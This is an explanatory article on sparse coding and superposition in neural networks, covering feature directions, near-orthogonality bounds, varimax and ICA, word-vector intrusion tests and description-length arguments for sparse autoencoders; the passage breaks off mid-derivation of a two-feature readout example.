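# Sparse coefficients, near-orthogonal directions and interpretable features in neural networks

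## What are features, coefficients and directions in a neural network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of steps called layers. Training gradually adjusts the numbers that govern each step until the outputs are good, so no engineer decides what the intermediate numbers should mean. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they mean. One of their main projects is to rewrite a network's internal state as a short sum of parts, each standing for something a person could name, such as "this text is French", "it quotes a statute" or "it is in verse".

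Much of the argument for this project comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argue that a network can keep track of more properties of its inputs than it has numbers to store them in, because only a few properties apply to any one input and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If they are right, a search for sums of only a few directions might find the properties themselves.

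### From neurons to directions

A network's internal state at one layer is an ordered list of numbers called an activation vector, or activation. In a typical layer, the network multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, adds a fixed list, and then applies a simple function to each entry separately (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). A common choice of function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron is one coordinate of the resulting list. In the language model Qwen3.5-27B, each activation has 5,120 numbers at each of 64 layers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of interpretability tools that the Qwen Team released for its own models.

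The obvious way to interpret an activation is one neuron at a time, and sometimes this works. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at a particular angle, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and those that respond to only one are called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace how a network works. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections.

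The neuron may be the wrong unit of analysis. An activation of *m* numbers is also a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the activation space, and this point can be described using axes other than the neuron axes. A direction in this space is a vector of length 1 that specifies how much each neuron changes relative to the others. With two neurons, one step along the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the first neuron by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. A step along (1, 0) changes only the first neuron, so a single neuron also corresponds to a direction.

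The inner product measures how much two vectors agree. To compute it, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. The inner product of (2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. For two vectors of length 1, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vectors at right angles are called orthogonal, and vectors whose cosine is close to but not exactly 0 are called near-orthogonal.

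A basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in the space in exactly one way, and in *m* dimensions it always has *m* members. The neuron axes form one basis, and any rotation of them forms another. Elhage and colleagues explain that whether the neuron axes are special depends on the layer. In the residual stream, the running activation that the layers of a language model read from and write to, one can multiply the activation by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that come next. The coordinates are then different, but the network computes the same function. This generally fails where a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, because the ReLU treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions. In those layers there is some pressure for features to line up with neurons, though they often do not.

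### An activation as a sum of features

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". Restricting the term to properties that people understand would exclude too much, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet.

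The standard model takes the features as given. Feature *i* has a feature direction **w**ᵢ, the vector in activation space along which the network writes it, and on each input it has a coefficient *f*ᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation is the sum

**h** = W**f** = *f*₁**w**₁ + *f*₂**w**₂ + *f*₃**w**₃ + …

with one term for each of *d* features. W is the table whose columns are the feature directions, and **f** is the list of coefficients. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, build their survey of the field on this equation.

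For example, a layer with two neurons might represent three features: French, with direction (1, 0); legal text, with direction (0, 1); and verse, with direction (0.6, 0.8). A French poem might have the coefficients 2, 0 and 1, which give the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The simplest way to read a feature back is to take the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction. This gives 2.6 for French, whose true coefficient is 2, and 0.8 for legal text, whose true coefficient is 0. These errors are called interference, and they occur because the directions are not all orthogonal. Each error is the coefficient of another active feature multiplied by the cosine between the two features' directions: 1 × 0.6 for French and 1 × 0.8 for legal text.

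The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that activations have this form. The network can still be nonlinear. For example, deciding whether a text is French takes a complicated, nonlinear computation, and only the last step, from the coefficients to the activation, has to be a weighted sum. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a small demonstration of the hypothesis. The researchers ran three generated pictures through an image network: an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activations for the first two pictures added up to approximately the activation for the third. In ten further examples, the sum matched the activation for the combined picture significantly better than a baseline did, whereas sums of the raw pixels did not. This is too little evidence to establish a general law, since it covers few examples and only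 one network. Shi and colleagues note that work on superposition needs only a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which some features are linear, and that researchers have reported counterexamples to the stronger version, in which all features are linear.

### Two senses of "sparse"

A list of coefficients is sparse when few of its entries are nonzero. The number of nonzero entries, written L0 or *k*, measures sparsity directly. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, is often used instead because it changes gradually rather than jumping between whole numbers, so a training procedure can reduce it in small steps. The French poem, with coefficients 2, 0 and 1, has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3. Doubling every coefficient doubles the L1 but does not change the L0.

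"Sparse" can also describe a feature that is active on few inputs, rather than an input on which few features are active. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016), a study of an older learning method, calls the first lifetime sparsity and the second population sparsity. The mean L0 is the sum, over all features, of the fraction of inputs on which each feature is active. If a million features are each active on one input in a thousand, every feature is rare, but the average input has a thousand active features. Conversely, every input might have just five active features while one feature, such as "this text is English", is active on nearly all inputs.

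Some older methods penalised units for being active too often across the training data, but *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) points out that this does not guarantee a sparse code for each input. In neuroscience, *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* describes sparseness across the data and sparseness on each input as surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes. For reading an activation, the number of features active on that input is the measure that matters, because absent features cause no interference.

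### Why a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition

Superposition means storing more recoverable features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. It would explain polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in representing several features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as an example with only two features can show.

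Suppose French lies along the first neuron and legal text along the second, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. French now has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and legal text (−0.71, 0.71), so a French contract with coefficients 3 and 1 has the activation (1.41, 2.83). Both neurons change when either feature changes, so each neuron looks polysemantic when inspected on its own. The two directions are still orthogonal, since their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features do not interfere. No information is lost either: the inner products of the activation with the two directions return 3 and 1, up to rounding, and rotating the axes back gives each feature its own neuron again. Shi and colleagues, who use this example, conclude that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, while the angles between feature directions do not. They add that polysemantic neurons also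 arise in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition.

The word "recoverable" matters in the definition because a hundred directions fit easily in a plane, but it is much harder to recover a hundred coefficients from two numbers. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of this requirement. It defines a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with another's, and if a single decoder accounts for nearly all of the variance of every coefficient. A decoder here is any procedure that estimates the coefficients from **h**. Sets with no more features than dimensions can also meet this definition, so having more features than dimensions is a separate condition. In an older sense, which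 Klindt and colleagues trace to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, "superposition" meant only that the representation of several things together is the sum of their separate representations. The rotated pair above is in superposition in this older sense, even though it has no more features than dimensions.

### Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

The feature directions in a real network are unknown, so researchers work with a set of candidate directions, called a dictionary. Each candidate is called an atom. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the space has dimensions, and some of its atoms must then overlap. If *m* atoms in an *m*-dimensional space are mutually orthogonal, they form a basis. A vector orthogonal to all of them would have a coordinate of zero along each one, so it would be the zero vector. Any further atom therefore has a nonzero cosine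 with at least one of the *m*.

The minimum overlap depends on the number of directions and dimensions. Shi and colleagues quote the Welch bound, which implies that the largest absolute cosine between any two of *d* directions in *m* dimensions is at least √((*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in a plane. It is about 0.014 for the 81,920 atoms that *Qwen-Scope* provides for each 5,120-number activation of Qwen3.5-27B, which is sixteen atoms per dimension. The directions in actual dictionaries may overlap far more.

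An overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many ways to write each activation, whereas a basis allows only one. In the made-up layer, the activation (3, 4) could be 3 of French plus 4 of legal text, or 5 of verse alone, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) is also (3, 4). Any blend of the two descriptions works as well. Someone who sees only the activation needs a further rule to choose between them. The usual rule is sparsity, which here favours verse, with an L0 of 1 against 2 and an L1 of 5 against 7. Most researchers apply this rule at scale with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary and rebuilds each activation from a few of its atoms.

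### Four claims

The case for reading networks this way rests on four claims: a network's features are sparse, their directions are nearly orthogonal, a search for sparse codes finds those features, and what the search finds means something to people. Each claim could be false while the others are true, so showing one does not establish the others.

Whether features are sparse depends on the network and its data, and an SAE's output alone cannot establish it. *Qwen-Scope* limits its SAEs in advance to 50 or 100 atoms per activation, so they would return short sums even if the network's features were not sparse.

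Sparsity does not guarantee near-orthogonality either, so whether the angles between directions are close to 90 degrees can be established only by measuring them. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. Words that tend to occur together often got similar directions, particularly when the networks had little room for the compressed records, and the directions for the months of the year formed a circle.

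Even if a network holds sparse features in nearly orthogonal directions, a search may find different ones. Levine asks whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that merely make the activations easier to describe. Some theorems guarantee recovery if the coefficients are exactly sparse and active in well-spread combinations, but the features of real networks tend to occur together.

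A feature can be genuine even if nobody can label it, as the unnoticed chemical structure in the protein network would be. Researchers worry more about the opposite case, where a description can fit a direction that plays no part in the network's computation. Shi and colleagues therefore ask for an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the feature and measure a resulting change in behaviour, before anyone claims that the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, but they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than a convenient description.

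## Why would sparse coefficients single out meaningful directions?

Suppose a set of activations lies in a plane, and we want to know which two directions in that plane are the feature directions. We can't identify them by how well they reconstruct the activations. If **h** = W**f**, where the columns of W are the directions and **f** contains their coefficients, then **h** = (WR)(R⁻¹**f**) for any rotation R, so we can rotate the directions, adjust the coefficients to match, and get exactly the same activations.

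Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1930s, when they analysed test scores. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of students who take an exam with many questions. Principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions along which data vary most, might show that two dimensions account for most of the differences between students. The two axes could be linguistic and mathematical ability or, if turned by 45 degrees, overall ability and how much stronger a student is in language than in mathematics. Both pairs of axes reproduce the scores equally well.

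Whether the data can reveal the true axes depends on the distribution of the coefficients. Suppose *f*₁ and *f*₂ are independent and both follow the standard Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The probability density of a pair is then proportional to exp(−*f*₁²/2) × exp(−*f*₂²/2) = exp(−(*f*₁² + *f*₂²)/2), which depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. The cloud of points therefore looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data will reveal the axes. But Rohe and Zeng point to a theorem by James Clerk Maxwell, which implies that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent coefficients with this property. If independent coefficients have any other distribution, the shape of the cloud gives some information about the axes. Sparse coefficients make the axes easy to see, because most of the points lie at the origin or on one of the axes.

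### Two features and a 45-degree turn

A small example shows how the L1 penalty can single out the feature directions. Two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has a coefficient of 1 when it is present. We can ignore inputs on which neither is present, since their L1 penalty is zero in any basis. Both features are present on a fraction *q* of the remaining inputs, and only one is present on the rest. We compare this basis with the same directions rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

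| Active features | Activation | Coefficients in the true basis | L1 | Coefficients in the rotated basis | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Second only | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41, 0 | 1.41 |

In the true basis the mean L1 is (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 2 = 1 + *q*. In the basis rotated by 45 degrees, every activation has an L1 of √2, or about 1.41, whatever *q* is. The true basis therefore has the lower mean L1 only if *q* is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For a rotation of θ degrees, between 0 and 45, the mean L1 is (1 + *q*) cos θ + (1 − *q*) sin θ. The graph of this function is an arch, so its minimum is at either 0 or 45 degrees. The mean L0, which counts nonzero coefficients, is 1 + *q* in the true basis and 2 − *q* in the rotated one, so the threshold for L0 is one half. If the two coefficients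 are instead independent standard Gaussians, the mean L1 is about 1.60 at every angle.

However rare two features are, *q* can be high if they usually occur together. Suppose the features are equally common, and that whenever one is present the other is present with probability *c*. Then *q* = *c*/(2 − *c*), and the L1 threshold corresponds to a *c* of about 0.59. If the features are independent, *c* is simply the frequency of each feature. Independent features that each occur on 10% of inputs are therefore well below the threshold, with an L1 penalty of 1.05 in the original basis and 1.41 in the rotated one. But if each feature occurs on only one input in a thousand and they accompany each other 60% of the time, *q* is 0.43 and the rotated basis has the lower penalty.

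In that case the first axis stands for "both features", and the sign of the coefficient on the second shows which of the two is present. Requiring non-negative coefficients, as SAEs with a ReLU do, rules out this basis because the activation (1, 0) would have a coefficient of −0.71.

### From simple structure to sparse coding

In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that analysts choose the rotation that leaves the fewest nonzero entries in each row of the table of coefficients. He called the result "simple structure" and complained that such a plausible idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". The statisticians had grounds to object, because if the factors are Gaussian, as the standard model assumed, no rotation is more correct than another.

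Thurstone rotated the axes by hand and judged the result by eye. In a convincing plot of two factors, most points lie near the origin or along two "radial streaks", with few in between. He was wary of plots whose points fill a circle evenly, because any choice of axes then looks arbitrary.

In 1958 Henry Kaiser replaced the judgement by eye with a formula called varimax. It squares the coefficients for each factor, computes the variance of the squares across the data, and chooses the rotation that maximizes the sum of these variances. A rotation leaves each row's sum of squares unchanged, so the variance rises when a few entries become large and the rest fall towards zero. In the example above, the squared coefficients of the activation (1, 0) add up to 1 in both bases, but the fourth powers of the coefficients add up to 1 in the true basis and 0.5 in the rotated one.

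Textbooks long recommended varimax because it made factors easier to interpret, but they also repeated the proof that rotations are arbitrary. Rohe and Zeng resolve the contradiction with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the average, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for any Gaussian. They prove that if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, varimax recovers them from unlimited data, up to order and sign. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. For example, a feature that is 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 8.1. So when Thurstone checked visually for sparsity, he was unknowingly checking the condition that lets varimax recover the factors.

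Rohe and Zeng recorded which of 102,660 words occurred in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. In plots of eight principal components, the articles formed streaks at odd angles, and after a varimax rotation the streaks lay along the axes. This is good evidence that the data have sparse structure, but weaker evidence that the factors are independent, which the theorem also requires. Independence is often doubtful. For example, students who are good with words tend to be good with numbers too. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023), which finds the factors one at a time, relies on the same two assumptions. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) considers data with many factors or with tails only slightly heavier than a Gaussian's, and identifies conditions under which varimax works and conditions under which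 it fails. The case of many factors matters for neural networks, which may have thousands of features at one layer.

In the 1980s, engineers developed a similar method, independent component analysis (ICA), to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people recorded by several microphones. A mixture of independent signals tends to be closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so ICA rotates the axes until the coefficients are as far from Gaussian as possible. For two independent features, each present on a tenth of inputs, the kurtosis is 8.1 along the true axes and about 5.6 along axes rotated by 45 degrees, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

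ICA also shows that sparsity is only one property that can single out the true directions. Suppose two independent coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1. They are not Gaussian, so ICA can recover the true axes from the data, which fill a square with sides parallel to those axes. But the mean L1 norm is 1 along the true axes and 0.94 along the diagonals, so minimising L1 would select the diagonals instead. A sparse search finds the true directions only if the true coefficients are sparse, or at least have many small values and a few large ones.

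A well-known success came from vision. Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals that respond to patterns with a particular position, orientation and scale, such as a short edge. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field took small patches of natural photographs and searched for a set of patterns that could rebuild every patch with few active coefficients. The patterns their program learned resembled those that simple cells respond to, even though it had no information about the brain. In another 1996 paper, Olshausen and Field show that PCA on patches of 8×8 pixels does not produce such a set of patterns, partly because the principal components are not confined to one part of the patch.

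Physiologists had measured the simple cells independently, so the match did not depend on anyone's opinion about whether a pattern looked meaningful. The match does not prove that the cortex uses the same cost function, though, and an oriented edge is far simpler than "this text is French". *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then made the dictionary of patterns overcomplete, as SAEs now do but varimax and the standard form of ICA do not.

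### Word vectors and the intruder test

Researchers tried the same idea on language well before SAEs became popular. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word a vector of a few hundred numbers, based on the words that occur near it. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, but people can rarely interpret the individual numbers. For instance, one dimension of an ordinary word2vec-style vector had "mining", "footballer", "population", "laps" and "settled" as its top words.

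To measure whether a dimension means something, researchers borrowed the word intrusion test from earlier work on topic models. The experimenter takes the words with the highest values on one dimension, usually four, and adds an intruder, a word that scores low on that dimension but high on another. Judges see the words in random order and try to find the intruder. For example, the intruder in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity" is "identity". If the top words have nothing in common, the judges can only guess, and with five words they will be right about 20% of the time.

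The first results came from a 2012 study by Brian Murphy and colleagues. According to Klindt and colleagues, judges in that study picked the intruder 46% of the time for dimensions from a standard matrix method closely related to PCA, and 92% of the time for sparse, non-negative dimensions. The two kinds of vectors did about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain scans, so the gain in interpretability did not come from better information about the words.

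In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues learned a dictionary for each of four existing sets of word vectors, with 10 or 20 times as many atoms as dimensions. They minimised the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients, and over 90% of the coefficients were zero. Three judges' accuracy rose from 57% on the original dimensions to 71% on the sparse ones. The sparse vectors also did better on average in tasks such as classifying news stories.

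*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) instead used an autoencoder, an early relative of today's SAEs, to represent each vector of 300 numbers with 1,000 units whose values lie between 0 and 1. Three workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform answered each intrusion question, and the majority choice counted. Precision rose from 23% to 68% for GloVe and from 26% to 75% for word2vec. For comparison, Subramanian and colleagues also ran the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues, which reached only 28% and 42%.

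Faruqui and colleagues had reported 71% for the same method. Differences between the tests could explain the gap, and they make the scores hard to compare. Faruqui and colleagues tested the dimensions with the greatest variance, whereas Subramanian and colleagues drew dimensions at random and used a smaller dictionary and different judges. Subramanian and colleagues also tuned their method on an automatic measure of how coherent the top words are, while Faruqui and colleagues tuned theirs on word similarity. Greater sparsity probably does not explain SPINE's lead, because its training target allowed the equivalent of 150 fully active units out of 1,000 for an average word. On GloVe, sparse coding with an L1 penalty scored only five points above the original dense vectors, so a sparse code can still be nearly as hard to interpret as a dense one.

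Because these methods enlarge the dictionary as well as making the coefficients sparse, they do not isolate the effect of choosing better axes. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) came closer to isolating it by applying varimax and related rotations to 300-dimensional vectors without adding dimensions. The paper replaced human judges with a ratio, the average distance from the intruder to the top words divided by the average distance among the top words. For word2vec-style vectors, the ratio was 1.26 before rotation and 1.48 after varimax, compared with 1.09 for sparse overcomplete vectors. After a related rotation, one dimension's top words were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet". A rotation leaves every distance between words unchanged, so the improvement over the original vectors can only come from better axes.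 But the ratio is a rough substitute for human understanding.

*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes the test with human judges as still the usual one for word vectors, and still uses SPINE as its point of comparison. The test has two weaknesses that also matter for SAEs. First, it covers only the words at the top of each list, so a dimension can pass even if the words that activate it more weakly are unrelated. Second, the right answer can depend on context. In Klindt and colleagues' example, "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

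### Few causes and short descriptions

The rotation example shows how sparsity can pick out the directions that generated the data. Showing that a person would find those directions meaningful requires a further argument.

One such argument begins with the observation that a photograph contains only a few of the thousands of kinds of objects that exist, and a sentence touches on only a few of the possible topics. If the things people have words for are also the things that occur a few at a time, a sparse code should have a unit for each. People also seem to describe things sparsely. Subramanian and colleagues cite experiments in which volunteers listed only a few characteristic properties of each familiar thing. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but would not say that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

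This argument is plausible for objects and topics but weaker elsewhere. The brightness of a photograph and the length of a text are easy to understand, but they are never absent. Objects also often appear together, as knives do with forks, and the rotation example shows what happens when features occur together too often. Klindt and colleagues also explicitly assume that a true feature is more interpretable than a mixture of features. For example, a neuron that responds to elephants makes more sense than one that responds to elephants and balls. This is reasonable for such examples, but it is an assumption about people that a theorem about sparse codes can't prove.

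Another argument is that short descriptions are easier to grasp. A person can keep in mind which five features out of thousands are active, but not 5,120 separate numbers. However, sparsity alone also favors a dictionary with one atom for every input, equal to that input's activation. Every code then has exactly one nonzero coefficient, the lowest L0 possible, and the reconstruction is perfect. But this dictionary is only a lookup table, and it shows nothing that two inputs have in common.

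For word vectors, the lookup table would have one unit per word. Subramanian and colleagues say that such vectors "would be highly interpretable" but would do much worse on practical tasks, since "cat" would be no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". They saw the start of this trade-off in their experiments, where using 2,000 or more units instead of 1,000 made the dimensions easier to interpret but severely reduced performance on the tasks. A high interpretability score can therefore be a sign that a dictionary has started to memorise its inputs.

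### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, answer the lookup-table objection by replacing sparsity with description length. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who has a dictionary for turning the message back into activations. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. Each active atom costs *B* bits for its coefficient, plus log₂ *D* bits to say which of the *D* atoms it is, so a message costs about

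L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits.

A lower L0 shortens the message, but it usually requires a larger dictionary, which makes each atom more expensive to name.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, at a precision of 7 bits per number. Sending all 768 numbers of an activation takes 7 × 768 = 5,376 bits. With an SAE that has 25,000 atoms, 65 of them active, each active atom takes 7 bits for its coefficient and about 14.6 bits to identify the atom, so the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favors the SAE, because its reconstructions miss 7% of the variance.

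For the lookup table, they imagine one atom for every possible passage of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Naming an atom takes 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds the two terms, giving 2,006. With this correction, the SAE's message is still shorter than the lookup table's, though by much less, and the lookup table's message is now shorter than the one for the raw activations.

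A smaller lookup table would even do better than the SAE by this measure. If the table covers only the activations in an actual dataset, say a billion of them, naming the right row takes about 30 bits. The table does worse only when we also count the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these out because their number does not grow with the amount of data. That is true of an SAE, whose 25,000 atoms add about 0.13 bits per activation when spread over a billion activations. But a lookup table with a row for each activation does grow with the data, and each row takes 5,376 bits, as many as sending the activation itself. Counting the dictionary therefore rules out the lookup table, because a dictionary saves bits only if many inputs share its atoms.

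A short message can be unintelligible, as a compressed file is when opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, which means that a person must be able to understand each feature separately, and that the explanation of several features together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. "Big", "blue" and "ball" combine in this way. Without this property, someone who wanted to understand 25,000 features would also have to study more than 300 million pairs. The sum **h** = W**f** guarantees that the vectors add up, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations do, and counting bits can't show whether they do.

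They tested the idea by training SAEs of different sizes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while holding the reconstruction error fixed. The sparsest SAEs learned atoms that looked like whole digits from the dataset, so they were starting to act as lookup tables. The least sparse learned small fragments. SAEs in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. A person would hope to find strokes, but this is one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the atoms by eye.

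Description length also helps with a problem that the rotation example left out, because the dictionary there had exactly as many atoms as there were features. A third atom pointing in the direction of their sum can represent every input on which both features are active, with one coefficient instead of two. This lowers the mean L1 from 1 + *q* to about 1 + 0.41*q* for any *q* above zero, so even features that are rarely active together get a redundant combined atom. Requiring non-negative coefficients does not prevent this. Ayonrinde and colleagues make the same point with L0, and suggest that this is one reason larger SAEs of language models split one feature into many, such as dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

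Counting bits gives a less greedy rule for when to add a combined unit. Suppose two on-off features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, reporting A and B separately takes about 0.94 bits per input. Reporting "A only", "B only" and "both" as three separate units takes 0.95, so adding the combined unit doesn't save bits. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the three units take only 0.69 bits, compared with 0.94 for reporting A and B separately. The combined unit then saves bits, but it would not match either original feature. Whether it would mean something to a person depends on what A and B are. People might well label a unit for "thunder and lightning" as "storm", but they might have no label for a unit that combines two topics one website happens to cover.

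## Why would a network store sparse features in nearly orthogonal directions?

The rotation example had two features in a plane, so their directions could be at right angles. A layer with 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a network that could use 769 features must either leave one out or store some in directions that aren't at right angles.

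Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with each other. Training reduces a network's errors, so it tends to separate directions whose interference increases those errors. But the network has too few dimensions to make every direction orthogonal, so some must overlap. Nearly orthogonal directions would be a compromise between these two pressures.

Sparsity reduces interference between features with overlapping directions, because fewer features are active on any one input. It does not itself push the directions towards right angles. Elhage and colleagues found that when features were dense, meaning active on most inputs, their small networks gave exactly orthogonal directions to the most important features and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features sparser, the networks represented more of them, in overlapping directions.

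### How many directions fit

Most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. If a separate coin toss sets each coordinate of two *m*-dimensional vectors to +1/√*m* or −1/√*m*, both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is a sum of *m* terms, each +1/*m* or −1/*m*. The terms mostly cancel, and the sum has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√*m*. In 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036, and a cosine of that size corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

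Lecture notes from the University of Washington use such vectors to prove that the number of directions that fit within a fixed tolerance ε grows exponentially with the dimension *m*. The chance that one pair has an absolute cosine above ε is at most 2 exp(−*m*ε²/2). Since *N* vectors form about *N*²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is at most *N*² exp(−*m*ε²/2). This is below 1 as long as *N* is below exp(*m*ε²/4), so there must be a set of *N* vectors in which every pair is within the tolerance.

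The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma leads to the same conclusion. It states that one can map *N* points into a space whose dimension is proportional to (log *N*)/ε² while changing the distances between them by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Lecture notes from the National Technical University of Athens apply it to *N* mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, whose endpoints are all √2 apart. The map roughly preserves the lengths and distances, and therefore the angles. With ε = 0.01, every angle stays between 87 and 93 degrees.

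"Exponentially many" can mislead at the size of real layers, though. In 768 dimensions, the formula exp(*m*ε²/4) guarantees about 32 million directions if cosines can be as large as 0.3, but only about 2,200 if the limit is 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, it guarantees six, fewer than the 768 directions in an orthogonal basis. In 5,120 dimensions, the guarantee for 0.1 is about 360,000. These are only lower bounds, so larger sets may exist, but the number of available directions depends on how much overlap a network can tolerate.

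The Welch bound on the largest overlap follows from a short calculation. The inner products of *d* unit vectors form a *d* × *d* table. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) add up to *d*. At most *m* of them are nonzero, because the vectors lie in *m* dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least *d*²/*m*, the value reached when *m* eigenvalues equal *d*/*m*. Subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal shows that the *d*(*d* − 1) squared cosines between different vectors add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. Their mean is therefore at least (*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1)). The largest squared cosine is at least the mean, so the largest overlap is at least the square root of this value, which is the Welch bound.

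For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.033. Random directions have a typical cosine of 0.036, so on average they overlap only slightly more than they would in the best possible arrangement. But among the 8.4 million pairs, we expect the largest cosine to be about 0.19, nearly six times the bound.

### Why the readout must be nonlinear

If 10 of these 4,096 features are active, each with a coefficient of 1, and their directions are random, the interference on any one readout is typically √10 × 0.036, or about 0.11. With 1,000 active features, it would be about 1.1, which is larger than the coefficients.

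An error of 0.11 is small for one feature, but it affects thousands of absent features on every input. Shi and colleagues consider *d* uncorrelated features in *m* dimensions, with a mean of zero, equal variances and directions of length 1. They show that if we read each feature with a simple inner product, the squared errors add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* times the variance of one feature. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, this is 4.3 times the total variance of all the features, so guessing zero every time would be more accurate. Giving 768 features a dimension each and dropping the others leaves an error of 0.81 times the total variance, and no linear readout can do better. Sparsity changes neither figure, because rarer features cause fewer errors but also leave less variance to reconstruct.

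A purely linear network therefore gains nothing by overlapping uncorrelated features, but overlap can help a great deal when the readout is nonlinear, because the readout can set small values such as 0.11 to zero while keeping large ones such as 1.

Shi and colleagues work out an exact example with two features on a single axis. Say French has the direction +1 and legal text the direction −1. Each is present independently with probability *p*, with a coefficient of 1 when present, so the activation is the single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. We read French as ReLU(*h*) and legal text as ReLU(−*h*). Both readings are correct if neither feature is present or if only one is. If both are present they cancel, *h* is zero, and we wrongly read both as absent. This happens with probability *p*², so the mean squared error for each feature is *p*². R², the fraction of a feature's variance that the readout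 accounts for, is then

R² = 1 − *p*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

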